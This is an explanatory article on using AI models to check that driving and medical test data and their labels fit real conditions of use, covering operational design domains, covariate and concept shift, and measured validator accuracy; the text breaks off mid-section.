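# Using AI to check that test inputs and labelled data fit real-world conditions of use

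## What it means for test data to fit the conditions of use

Before developers release an AI system, they test it on stored examples and count how often it answers correctly. The count is useful only if the examples resemble the inputs the system will receive in real use, and if the stored answers would also be correct in that setting. Some developers now use another AI model to check both conditions.

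Whether a driving clip is good test data depends on where the car will drive. For example, a labeller might write "correct" on a clip of a car that stops at a red light in Ohio, waits for a gap and turns right. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), a set of driving questions from six countries, lists the United States and China as places that permit this turn under most conditions, and Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore as places that generally prohibit it. A team preparing a car for Tokyo could not use the label, but could still use the frames, for instance to test whether the car detects the red lamp and the stop line. A team preparing a car for Shanghai could probably keep both.

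A system's conditions of use are the places, people, rules and circumstances in which it will actually operate. Makers of driving systems write some of these down as an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions, such as weather, road type and region, that they designed the system for. Actual roads can differ from the ODD, especially because published ODDs are often vague. An input set is a collection of inputs, such as images, clips or prompts, without correct answers attached. A labelled pair is one input together with the answer or action that someone recorded as correct for it. The Ohio frames are an input set on their own and form a labelled pair when combined with the word "correct".

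### Two kinds of mismatch

Let x stand for an input and y for its correct answer. The chance of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given input. Either can change when a system moves to a new setting. Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x) concept shift.

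Road signs are an example of a change in P(x). *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2026) points out that even within the European Union, warning signs have a white background in Germany and a yellow one in Poland, and Sweden's general warning sign has a vertical line in place of the exclamation mark. A detector trained on German roads may miss a Polish sign. The label "traffic sign" is still correct for both, so the fix is to add more pictures from Poland.

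Chinese bus lanes are an example of a change in P(y | x). Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that cars may use these lanes at some hours and get an automatic ticket at others. The correct answer for the same lane markings can therefore change within a day. More footage of bus lanes doesn't help unless someone also records the hour. In medicine, a new treatment guideline likewise changes the right answer for a familiar image, whereas a new scanner produces unfamiliar images.

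Real data often have both faults. People in Japan drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the Ohio clip also doesn't look exactly like Tokyo.

A check of inputs alone cannot catch a change in P(y | x), because it doesn't use the label. Whether the checker measures the distance between images, ticks off weather and road types, or asks a model if a picture could come from Tokyo, the result stays the same if someone flips the label. Suppose 1,000 American clips pass such a check, and 40 of them show a right turn on red labelled "correct action". Two candidate systems for Japan are tested on these clips and match all the other labels. The system that waits at the light scores 96% and the one that turns scores 100%, so the team picks the system that breaks Japanese law. Reweighting the clips so that junctions appear as often as they do in Tokyo doesn't fix this,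 and it widens the gap if Tokyo has more of these junctions.

How to classify a case depends partly on what the developer counts as the input. If every frame comes with a position and a time, each input in the bus lane example has one right answer, at least until the rules change. The remaining problem is a shortage of frames from the right places and hours, which is a change in P(x). This is a good reason to keep the place and time with every recording. Ma and colleagues deliberately withheld the country to test whether driving models could infer it from number plates and signs. There is no need to withhold it from a model that checks data, especially as models' own knowledge of local rules is weak. When the same researchers used a model to screen their scenes, they gave it the country and the local rule.

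Specifying the country of use is sometimes not precise enough, because traffic rules can vary within it. In October 2026, a test car with software from the Chinese firm Momenta drove 11.38 km through Paris without a human takeover, according to Caijing's *JAECOO × Momenta完成首个无接管凯旋门智驾挑战* (2026). The route included the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe, where cars entering from the right have priority, whereas on most French roundabouts the cars already circulating do. Two frames that each show one car about to enter a roundabout and another already on it can therefore need opposite priority labels, even if they were recorded only a few kilometres apart.

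### Driving systems that changed countries

The best documented recent case of a system moving to new conditions is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which moved from the United States to Europe. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 and then sought approval for the whole EU. Tesla had offered regulators its own safety statistics. Kirkham and Mannes, in *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, describe a slide for Swedish officials on which Tesla claimed that cars using the system travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic".

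The figure was weak even for American roads, because Tesla compared crashes that set off its cars' airbags with a national rate that includes much milder crashes, and compared its own fairly new cars with an older national fleet. Even a sound figure would have been hard to apply in Europe, because it would describe American roads, rules and software. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

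RDW gathered evidence locally. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 of the agency's own test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. The Dutch minister responsible later told parliament that Tesla's statistics had not formed the basis of the approval, according to Reuters. In September Tesla published European figures, reported in Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*, showing 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas had in the same five countries. The comparison covers the same countries and make of car, but it may still involve different kinds of driving, since drivers choose when to switch the system on and motorway driving differs from town driving.

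The correct labels have also been changing. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved a cut in how far the system may exceed the speed limit in Europe, from 50% to 10%. If a test item shows 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the label "within the permitted margin" is right under the old cap but wrong under the new one. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the system may also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the limit with certainty, which departs from current legislation. More changes may follow, as EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December (European Transport Safety Council, *Q&A*, 2026) and the European Commission still wants safety changes (Matta, *Tesla FSD*).

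Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. To prepare for London, it had local professional drivers, trained for the job, cover tens of thousands of miles there before it switched on the autonomous software with specialists behind the wheel. It also used the early mileage to train the software in a simulated London. In an interview with Koopman for *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, described two ways conditions differ between cities. Sirens sound slightly different in each city, which changes the inputs. Flashing lights "mean different things in different cities", so the same input may need a different label.

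Tesla's arrival in China in 2025 went worse. In a test by a Chinese car review team, its system committed 34 traffic violations and needed 24 interventions from the driver, according to Carscoops. Automotive World reported that two Chinese rivals committed 14 violations each in the same test. One test by car reviewers can't show whether unfamiliar rules or the system's general quality caused the violations, so this is suggestive at best. But Tesla did have trouble getting local data. Musk said that China would not let training video leave the country and that the US government would not let Tesla train there, so his team used videos of Chinese streets from the internet. Such videos provide inputs that show what the streets look like, but they don't come with a checked record of what a car should do there.

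Cost is another obstacle. Chen Yichi, chief technology officer of KPIT China, told an industry conference that clients often cut the data part of their overseas projects and sold the cars first, with driving features off or only partly active (Gasgoo, *Exporting Smart Driving*, 2026). Developers who want the features on but can't afford enough local data have to search their home-market recordings for whatever still fits conditions abroad.

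### Why developers ask a model to do the checking

There are too many recordings for people to sort through. Waymo says it drives over 4 million autonomous miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour and two stored frames a second, one camera per car would produce about 1.4 billion frames in that week. At five seconds a frame, checking them all would take two million hours, which is a 40-hour week for 50,000 people. Checking one frame in a thousand would still take 50 people working full time, and they would need to know the traffic law of the destination.

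This explains the interest in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input. An AI validator is a model of either kind that a developer uses to judge whether an input or a labelled pair fits the conditions of use. Wu and colleagues considered manual inspection of street-level imagery extremely challenging. They had a vision-language model list the shape, colours and symbol of each traffic sign, then used the lists to find places whose signs differ most from German ones.

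Ma and colleagues also used a model to check labelled pairs, in this case about 5,800 driving questions with answers that remained after an early round of filtering. Experts and a Claude model each reviewed the same random tenth of the pairs. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its verdicts agreed with the experts' 91% of the time, then had it check the full set. They found it too expensive to run a large vision-language model over every frame of the raw material, so they used a cheaper object detector to filter the frames first.

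### What a validator can get wrong

An AI validator's verdict on a labelled pair has four possible outcomes. For an input set the table is the same without the labels.

| | Validator accepts | Validator discards or flags |
|---|---|---|
| Item fits and its label is right there | Correct acceptance | False rejection: the developer loses good data or pays someone to look again. If unusual scenes go first, the test becomes easier than the road. |
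| Item does not fit, or its label is wrong there | False validation: a system earns credit for a wrong action or loses it for a right one. In training data, the item teaches the wrong action. | Correct rejection |

False validation is usually more dangerous than false rejection, because people tend to recheck flagged items but not accepted ones. If a developer deletes flagged items automatically, nobody rechecks them, and false rejections go unnoticed too.

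Precision and recall summarise the table. Precision is the share of the items a checker selects that are correct selections. Recall is the share of the items it should select that it does select. Both depend on what the checker is meant to select, which for a validator can be either the good items or the bad ones.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs, of which 9,000 fit the conditions of use and 1,000 don't. The validator accepts 8,500 of the pairs that fit and 400 of those that don't, and rejects the rest.

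| What the validator picks out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Good pairs, by accepting them | 8,500 of 8,900 (95.5%) | 8,500 of 9,000 (94.4%) |
| Bad pairs, by rejecting them | 600 of 1,100 (54.5%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 95.5% precision for this validator, even though it lets 40% of the bad pairs through. Anyone who quotes precision or recall should say which items the validator was picking out.

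The overall agreement rate is even less informative. The validator in this example gives the right verdict on 9,100 of the 10,000 pairs, or 91%, but a validator that accepted everything would reach 90% without catching a single invalid pair. The 91% that Ma and colleagues report is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the errors divide between false validations and false rejections. It is probably also slightly too high, since they tuned the model's instructions on the same questions they used to measure agreement.

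## Writing down the conditions of use so that a model can check them

Before a developer can ask a model whether a clip fits the conditions of use, someone has to write those conditions precisely enough that two careful people would agree on the answer. For driving systems, the obvious starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), but most of the ODDs that makers publish are too vague for this.

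### What published ODDs leave open

*ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum) compares the ODDs of ten driver-assistance systems. Two are from comma.ai, which makes the open-source system openpilot, one is Super Cruise from General Motors' GMC brand, and seven are Tesla features. The paper uses 2023 manuals and documentation, so the wording may have changed since.

All three companies exclude some kinds of weather, but their exclusions differ. GMC's manual excludes "rain", while comma.ai excludes only "heavy rain". Tesla excludes "heavy rain" for six of its features and "rain" for the seventh, Full Self-Driving (Beta). A clip recorded in drizzle therefore seems to fall outside the ODD of Super Cruise and inside that of openpilot. This is uncertain, because comma.ai may mean by "heavy rain" what GMC means by "rain". Only footage with no rain at all is a safe choice for both systems.

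Several of the ODDs also exclude "sharp" curves without giving a radius or an angle. Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that a racing driver and a beginner would disagree about which curves are sharp, although engineers have long had exact measures of curvature.

The researchers then tried to apply one of these texts themselves. They split openpilot's ODD into 11 conditions, and each of them checked 1,500 images against all 11. Their verdicts were inconsistent, so they agreed on rules for the difficult cases and checked every image again. They then judged that 46.4% and 42.4% of the images from comma.ai's own two datasets were outside openpilot's ODD, most often because of an intersection.

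Those two figures probably overstate the problem, because half of the sample were images on which different versions of openpilot disagreed sharply about the steering angle, and such images made up only 2% of the footage. Among images on which the versions agreed, which made up 13% of the footage, the shares that fell outside were 23.6% and 11.2%, which is still a lot for data from the system's own maker.

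Two other images, of a drive-thru and a hiking trail, met every written condition, although nobody can have intended them to. Like most of the ten, openpilot's ODD is mainly a list of exclusions, such as intersections, ramps, sharp curves and bad weather, and a hiking trail on a clear day may have none of them. A validator that accepts the trail has applied the text correctly. A more capable model might reject the trail anyway, but the developer would then depend on the model's guess about what comma.ai meant, with no written rule to check it against.

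### Taxonomies, defaults and measures

Such gaps are less likely when developers work from an existing taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of condition that can matter. The international standard ISO 34503 sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy and for a format for defining an ODD with it, according to the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. OpenODD, a standard from the industry association ASAM, lets developers write an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file that software can read.

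In an earlier concept document for OpenODD, ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can list everything a car might meet. For an ODD to be complete, ASAM asks that it place every attribute in the chosen taxonomy either inside or outside its boundary, and that the attributes be measurable and verifiable. Someone writing an ODD who has to fill in the entry for road type can hardly avoid deciding whether restaurant car parks are included.

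The author also has to choose a default for whatever the list leaves out. A permissive default accepts anything the text does not exclude, which is how the hiking trail got through, while a restrictive default accepts only what the text includes. The restrictive default is usually better for choosing test data, because a forgotten entry then excludes some good clips rather than letting in bad ones.

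Some carmakers already write some of their conditions this way. According to Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (2024), Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot works only on the autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. But it hands control back to the driver in "heavy rain" and "adverse traffic conditions", terms as vague as any in the Tesla manual. China's first two approvals for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions are similarly mixed. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that a Changan model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on specific expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing. A validator can check the speed and the road from the recording's position data, but the Changan approval also requires "traffic congestion", and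 someone would still have to decide how to measure that.

Replacing a vague word such as "sharp" with a measure can take some thought. On a flat curve, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the curve. At a radius of 250 metres this is about 3.1 m/s² at 100 km/h but less than 0.8 m/s² at 50 km/h, so a curve of the same radius can be sharp on one road and gentle on another. A developer could replace "sharp" with "needs more than 2 m/s² at the speed limit" and check this from a map, instead of having a vision-language model estimate the radius from a single frame.

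Light is similar. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives low, bright sun as a reason to include lighting in an ODD, since cameras may work poorly in it. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, uses a minimum of 500 lux (a unit of illumination) as an example of a stated limit. Cameras adjust their exposure, so a picture's brightness is a poor guide to lux. To check the limit, the developer needs a light sensor in the car or a rule based on the time and the height of the sun.

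Rabe's method covers drones as well as cars, and for a drone it records altitude explicitly, because altitude changes what the camera sees. The developer starts with a plain-language description, lists the relevant dimensions, and turns these into a formal set of scenarios. The developer then compares the dataset with the scenarios, removes data that doesn't belong and collects what is missing. Rabe has not yet run the planned tests on standard driving datasets, so there is no evidence yet of how much the method improves a dataset.

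### One sentence as five questions

The documentation for openpilot warns that the system may not work in "poor visibility (heavy rain, snow, fog, etc.)" or in weather "that may interfere with sensor operation". Hildebrandt and colleagues turned this warning into a single yes-or-no question that repeats the whole list. They split another sentence into separate questions about curves, ramps and intersections, and the weather warning can be split in the same way. The limits in the table below are invented for illustration. A real developer would test the system to find where its performance starts to drop.

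| Words in the ODD | Question (a "yes" puts the clip outside) | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "heavy rain" | Did more than 4 mm of rain an hour fall at this place and time? | Weather records |
| "snow" | Does snow hide any marking of the car's own lane within 30 metres? | Vision-language model |
| "fog" | Does fog hide vehicles or lane markings that are less than 100 metres away? | Vision-language model, with distances from a map or laser scanner |
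| "interfere with sensor operation" | Does water, ice or dirt cover or blur more than a tenth of the picture? | Image-processing software |
| "etc." | Does dust, smoke, hail or spray hide the vehicle ahead or the edge of the lane? | Vision-language model |

Each question covers one condition, so a "yes" tells the developer why a clip failed. "Yes" means "outside the conditions of use" in every row, which makes the verdicts harder to mix up. The model answers only the questions that can be settled from the clip, and other records are used for the rest. Local traffic rules belong in the same document as the questions because the validator needs them to check labels.

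The validator also needs a third answer, "cannot tell". For example, if a clip has lost its time stamp, nobody can look up the rainfall. Hildebrandt and colleagues asked their models for a yes or a no and recorded "undefined" when they got neither, which happened often with one of the two models. They suggest rewording the instructions so that the model answers yes or no. That would probably raise its measured accuracy, but it seems wrong for choosing test data, because nobody can tell a forced guess from a real answer afterwards. It is safer to have a person check these clips or to check them against another source of data.

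To combine the answers, the developer can accept a clip if every answer is "no", set it aside if any answer is "yes", and have someone look at the rest. Suppose a validator answers each of 11 questions with "yes" or "no", is right 97% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It then accepts 0.97¹¹, or about 72%, of the clips that fit. It accepts a clip that breaks exactly one condition with probability 0.03 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 2%. Adding questions therefore reduces false validations but increases false rejections. Real errors are not independent, since one blurred frame can cause several wrong answers, but adding questions should still have both effects. A question about something that doesn't affect the system only causes good data to be rejected.

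Even a well-worded question has borderline cases. In the snow question, slush between the lane markings should probably count as "no", and a marking that shows faintly through thin snow could count as either "yes" or "no". The easiest way to find these cases, which Hildebrandt and colleagues ended up using, is to have two or more people answer the same questions separately for about a hundred clips and compare their answers question by question. Wherever their answers differ, they write a rule. The rules then go into the model's instructions, preferably with an example of each.

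It also helps to store the answer to each question, and any measured value, along with the overall verdict. If new wipers let the developer raise the rain limit from 4 mm to 6 mm an hour, the developer can find the clips that now fit by searching the stored values, without running a model on them again. One use of a formal ODD that ASAM lists is working out which scenarios a new version adds or removes. Clips outside the ODD are worth keeping in a separate set. Rain can start halfway through a journey, and these clips can test whether the system detects that it has left its ODD and responds safely.

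### Letting a model help with the wording

Models can also help write the conditions. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a partly automated method called FODSE. It refines a loosely worded ODD attribute, such as "lane markings", into a structured specification, then checks which of the specified variants appear in a dataset.

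The method combines three techniques. Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's instructions, so the specification doesn't rest only on what the model learned in training. A vision-language model compares the specification with the pictures. Prompt learning uses examples to improve the instructions.

On two widely used driving datasets, FODSE classified an extended set of lane marking variants with up to 96.8% accuracy and types of road user with up to 97.8%. Experts who assessed the specifications found them less ambiguous. Two of the five researchers work at General Motors, so at least one large carmaker is interested in the problem.

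The results are encouraging for conditions of this kind, but lane markings and road users are among the easier ones to check because they are visible objects with fairly clear categories. "Heavy rain" is a matter of degree, and it may not be possible to judge from a picture. Both percentages are also best results and may not hold for rare variants, such as temporary markings at roadworks, which may be what a dataset from another country lacks.

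### Conditions that no picture shows

In medicine, some conditions of use can't be checked from an image. Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and describes the intended patients as "adults with suspected pneumonia in emergency departments". That description can be split into at least three questions. Was the patient 18 or older on the day of the X-ray? Did the doctor order it because of suspected pneumonia? Did an emergency department order it?

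All three answers are in the hospital's records. A model that sees only the image might estimate the patient's age, but it can't know what the doctor suspected. If the developer asks it anyway, it may answer based on whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. A test set chosen that way would leave out most of the patients whom doctors suspected of having pneumonia but who didn't have it. The company needs those patients to measure how often its software raises a false alarm.

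### What the rules require

In the European Union, developers may soon have a legal duty to show that their data fit the setting of use. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. As far as the system's intended purpose requires, the data must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

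The Act doesn't define the four adjectives. For the X-ray software, they could reasonably refer to the countries where hospitals use it, the emergency department, how doctors there order and read X-rays, and whether the software sorts the queue or suggests a diagnosis. Each can become one or more questions like those in the table.

The duty does not apply yet. EU legislators postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit requirements for a product where other EU law already gives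 equal protection.

Article 10 does not bind car makers directly, because Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the vehicle approval law, from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so rules similar to Article 10 may come to apply to cars.

For cars, the more immediate source is the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires makers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to document a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The January 2026 draft also requires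 makers to describe the ODD, including geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

A maker who follows this list has most of the headings for a data check, but not necessarily the measures. GlobalAutoRegs lists "ODD description taxonomy" among the matters the original UN texts did not address, so two makers could still use "heavy rain" in different senses. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to make clear that dependencies exist between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves. For example, a system might be allowed to drive at 80 km/h on a dry road but only at 50 km/h in rain. A validator that checks speed and rain separately would accept a clip at 80 km/h in light rain, so the developer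 needs a question that covers both together.

The global regulation has no force until countries bring it into national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each signatory is expected to begin that process but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. A parallel UN regulation covers countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, this regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. China also published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

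These driving rules cover systems that drive without constant supervision. The ten systems in the comparison all needed an attentive driver, so their makers could still write "heavy rain" without giving a limit under the new regulation. Anyone checking data against such an ODD will have to supply the missing limits and record who chose them.

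## Checking recorded inputs against the conditions

Once a developer has turned the conditions of use into yes-or-no questions, a model can answer them for every stored image. Hildebrandt and colleagues built an early system that does this for driving data, ODD-diLLMma, and compared its answers with their own. They used models from 2023, so the scores don't indicate how well a validator can do now. But the results show how a validator can answer most questions correctly and still accept most of the images it should reject. Newer models make some of the same errors.

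### From an image to a verdict

The system takes a set of images and a written ODD. Either a person or a language model rewrites each condition as a question, such as "Is the road we are driving on an intersection?" For openpilot, the researchers wrote 11 questions by hand. A vision-language model then receives an image, a question and a note that the image comes from a car's front camera, and must answer yes or no.

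Replies do not always follow that format, so a program searches each one for a yes or a no and converts the result to a code of 0 for inside the ODD, 1 for outside or −1 for undefined. The 11 codes for an image form its compliance vector. An image of a dry road on a clear day with a junction ahead should produce ten 0s and a 1 in the position for intersections. The system accepts an image only if all 11 codes are 0, so one "yes" or unclear reply is enough to reject it.

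### People's verdicts and the models' verdicts

The researchers checked the models' accuracy against their own verdicts on the same 1,500 images, 500 from each of three sources. They had placed 46.4% and 42.4% of the samples from two comma.ai datasets outside openpilot's ODD. The share was 63.4% for the third source, a worldwide collection of dashcam videos with no connection to comma.ai. More than a third of the dashcam sample was still usable, and the researchers estimate that the full collection holds about 189,000 usable images of the kinds they sampled.

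Across the three sources, 739 images fitted the ODD and 761 did not. The researchers ran two models on them: GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, and a smaller open model based on Vicuna. They ran the Vicuna model again with better instructions, which they found by trying 100 versions on a tenth of the images. The table gives precision and recall calculated from the researchers' counts, treating images that fit the ODD as positives. The last column shows the result if a developer skipped the check.

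| | GPT-4V | Vicuna | Vicuna, tuned instructions | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit images accepted (of 739) | 294 | 573 | 656 | 739 |
| Unfit images accepted (of 761) | 104 | 650 | 514 | 761 |
| Precision | 73.9% | 46.9% | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Recall | 39.8% | 77.5% | 88.8% | 100% |
| Share of unfit images accepted | 13.7% | 85.4% | 67.5% | 100% |

With its original instructions, Vicuna accepted a larger share of the unfit images than of the fit ones, so its filtering left the set slightly less suitable than before. Tuning the instructions led it to accept more fit images and fewer unfit ones, but it still accepted two thirds of the unfit images.

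GPT-4V was much stricter, partly because it detected more problems and partly because its answers were often uncertain, which the system counts against accepting an image. A developer who used its output as test data would lose 60% of the good images, and about a quarter of the accepted images (104 of 398) would still be unfit.

### How 94% accuracy per question becomes 56% precision

The tuned Vicuna answered 94.2% of the individual questions correctly, but precision was 56.1%, partly because each image needs 11 correct answers. If errors were independent, the model would get all 11 right for about 52% of images (0.942¹¹).

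The 52% is close to the 56.1% only by coincidence, since they measure different things. Independent errors would have made the validator too strict, so that it accepted about 52% of the fit images and only about 3% of images that break a single condition. Its precision would then have been about 94% if every unfit image broke just one condition. The tuned Vicuna actually accepted 89% of the fit images and 68% of the unfit ones, so its errors must have come mostly from missing broken conditions.

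Accuracy per question can be high even when a program misses many breaches, because most images break few or no conditions. About 960 of the 16,500 answers (1,500 images times 11 questions) were wrong. Accepting 514 unfit images takes at least 514 wrong answers, which is only 3% of the total. If each of the 761 unfit images broke exactly one condition, a program that answered "no breach" to every question would be right 95.4% of the time and would accept all 1,500 images.

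Ranking the models by accuracy per question would also have put them in the wrong order. GPT-4V had the highest precision but the lowest accuracy, 84.4%, because its unclear replies counted as errors. The untuned Vicuna's accuracy was 92.6%. The highest accuracy for any single condition, 99.7%, was for steeply banked roads, probably because hardly any of the images show them.

A more useful figure is the share of real breaches that the model caught, calculated separately for each condition. If the sample contains only three foggy images, the developer needs to find more before drawing any conclusion about fog.

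### What "147% more efficient" means

Hildebrandt and colleagues report that their system improves efficiency by up to 147% over purely manual work. The figure comes from a search for faults in openpilot. The developer has 250 images from comma.ai's 2016 dataset for which versions of openpilot produced steering angles more than 45 degrees apart. Only 77 of the images are inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the developer wants to find these because they may reveal a real fault.

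GPT-4V accepted 25 of the 250 images, and 19 of those were inside the ODD. A random selection of 25 would be expected to include about eight. In the researchers' terms, the developer finds 24.7% of the relevant images by looking at 10% of the total, which is 2.47 times as many as random selection would find, or 147% more.

This saves work for a developer who wants a few good examples quickly, and it is the best result from any model on any of the three datasets. But the other 58 relevant images are among the 225 that the model rejected, so finding them all means looking through every image. The tuned Vicuna's best result was an improvement of 28.7%, on comma.ai's newer dataset, where it found 80.3% of the relevant images and left the developer 62.4% of all the images to look at. Someone who needs most of the relevant images would prefer that result, even though the improvement is smaller.

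### Finer conditions and newer models

Eleven conditions are few compared with a full ODD taxonomy. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test with 232 concepts and ten pictures for each. Three of the four researchers were at Volkswagen. The concepts include road signs, lane markings, weather, roadside scenery and problems such as signs that are hard to read. A model passed on a picture if its answer included the concept the researchers had chosen it to show.

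They first tried nine ways of instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o. Recall here is the share of pictures whose chosen concept the model named.

| Instructions | Recall |
|---|---|
| Five expert roles, each with its own list of concepts and reasoning steps | 0.73 |
| The same, with each role also given the results of earlier roles | 0.68 |
| Five roles, with clearer names for the concepts | 0.65 |
| Five roles | 0.59 |
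| All the linked stages in a single set of instructions | 0.59 |
| Five roles, given only the eight concept descriptions that best match the model's own account of the scene | 0.53 |
| One list of all 232 concepts | 0.40 |
| One list, then a recheck of the answers | 0.36 |
| Type of street first, then only the concepts expected on such a street | 0.22 |

Splitting the list among roles, such as a weather expert and a road markings expert, raised recall from 0.40 to 0.59 with fairly short instructions. Adding reasoning steps raised it to 0.73, but the instructions took more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of words) per picture, compared with about 1,400 for the plain list, and the model had to process each picture five times. Clearer label names are an easy improvement. For example, the researchers replaced "number" with "painted_speed_or_route_number".

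Making later questions depend on earlier answers mostly lowered recall. If the model mistakes a motorway for a country road in the first step, the right concepts may be missing from the list in the second step. It is safer to ask the model each question about the image separately and combine the answers afterwards.

The evidence against rechecking is weaker. Checking whether the picture supports each label will mainly remove labels, so it can hardly raise recall, and the test doesn't measure whether it removes wrong ones. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) found that a similar two-stage method improved the tagging of ordinary photographs. A model first proposes a short list of labels, usually less than a tenth of the possible ones, and then answers a yes-or-no question to confirm or reject each. This method suits a developer who wants fewer wrong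 labels. But it can't recover a label missing from the short list, so it is a poor way to look for fog or roadworks in data that should contain neither.

With the best instructions, recall in this comparison was 0.73 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for GPT-4o and, among open models, 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.45 for Molmo-72B. Stronger models have since come out, so higher recall is probably possible now. But the pictures were easier than most recorded footage, because the researchers picked each one to show its concept clearly, mostly in daylight.

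Recall alone can also overstate a model's performance, since a model that listed all 232 concepts for every picture would score 1.0. A second test also measured precision, by having the models name and locate things in pictures from Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset with fewer and more common categories. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92, while Gemini had 0.71 and 0.98. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because a false alarm in a moving car could cause an unnecessary stop in traffic. For choosing test data, Gemini's balance seems better if the categories are things the ODD excludes. A false alarm then means losing a good image or a few seconds of someone's time, whereas a missed object puts an unfit image in the test.

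The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to monitor the ODD on its own in a car. They consider it good enough for offline work, such as auditing routes in advance or preparing compliance reports, where people can correct the remaining errors. Checking test data is also offline work, but reviewers who look only at flagged images won't find the conditions the model missed in the unflagged ones.

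### Missed objects and difficult light

Most published ODDs are lists of exclusions, so a model that overlooks things will tend to accept inputs that should be excluded. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models overlook road users and traffic lights. The researchers gave three models 1,000 daytime images from Boston and asked them to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian on the road, and every traffic light whose colour was visible. Two people had labelled the same images under the same rules.

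The open model LLaVA produced a perfect list for 7.8% of the images, GPT-4o for 22.9% and GPT-4.5-preview for 28.7%. This standard is strict, since omitting one car from a long queue makes the list wrong, and few ODDs depend on the exact number of cars. Whether a model tends to miss objects or invent them matters more. GPT-4o missed 2,123 objects and invented 154, a ratio of about 14 to one. The ratio was about six to one for GPT-4.5-preview and two to one for LLaVA. All three are older models, but if newer ones also miss more objects than they invent, "no pedestrians on the road" is a riskier condition to check than "at least one pedestrian on the road".

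The researchers also tested whether models can catch such errors without human labels. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o checked whether the other four descriptions supported the first. The check was right about 92% of the descriptions it approved, but it approved only 8% of the correct ones. The standard for "correct" must have been looser here, because 690 of LLaVA's descriptions counted as correct, while the earlier comparison found only 78 perfect lists. A developer could use such a check to find a small set of fairly safe items, but it would be useless for clearing a large dataset, since it approved only 62 of the 1,000 descriptions.

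Weather is harder to judge at night. An appendix to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which newer open models tagged the weather in 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day. The results for one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, varied widely.

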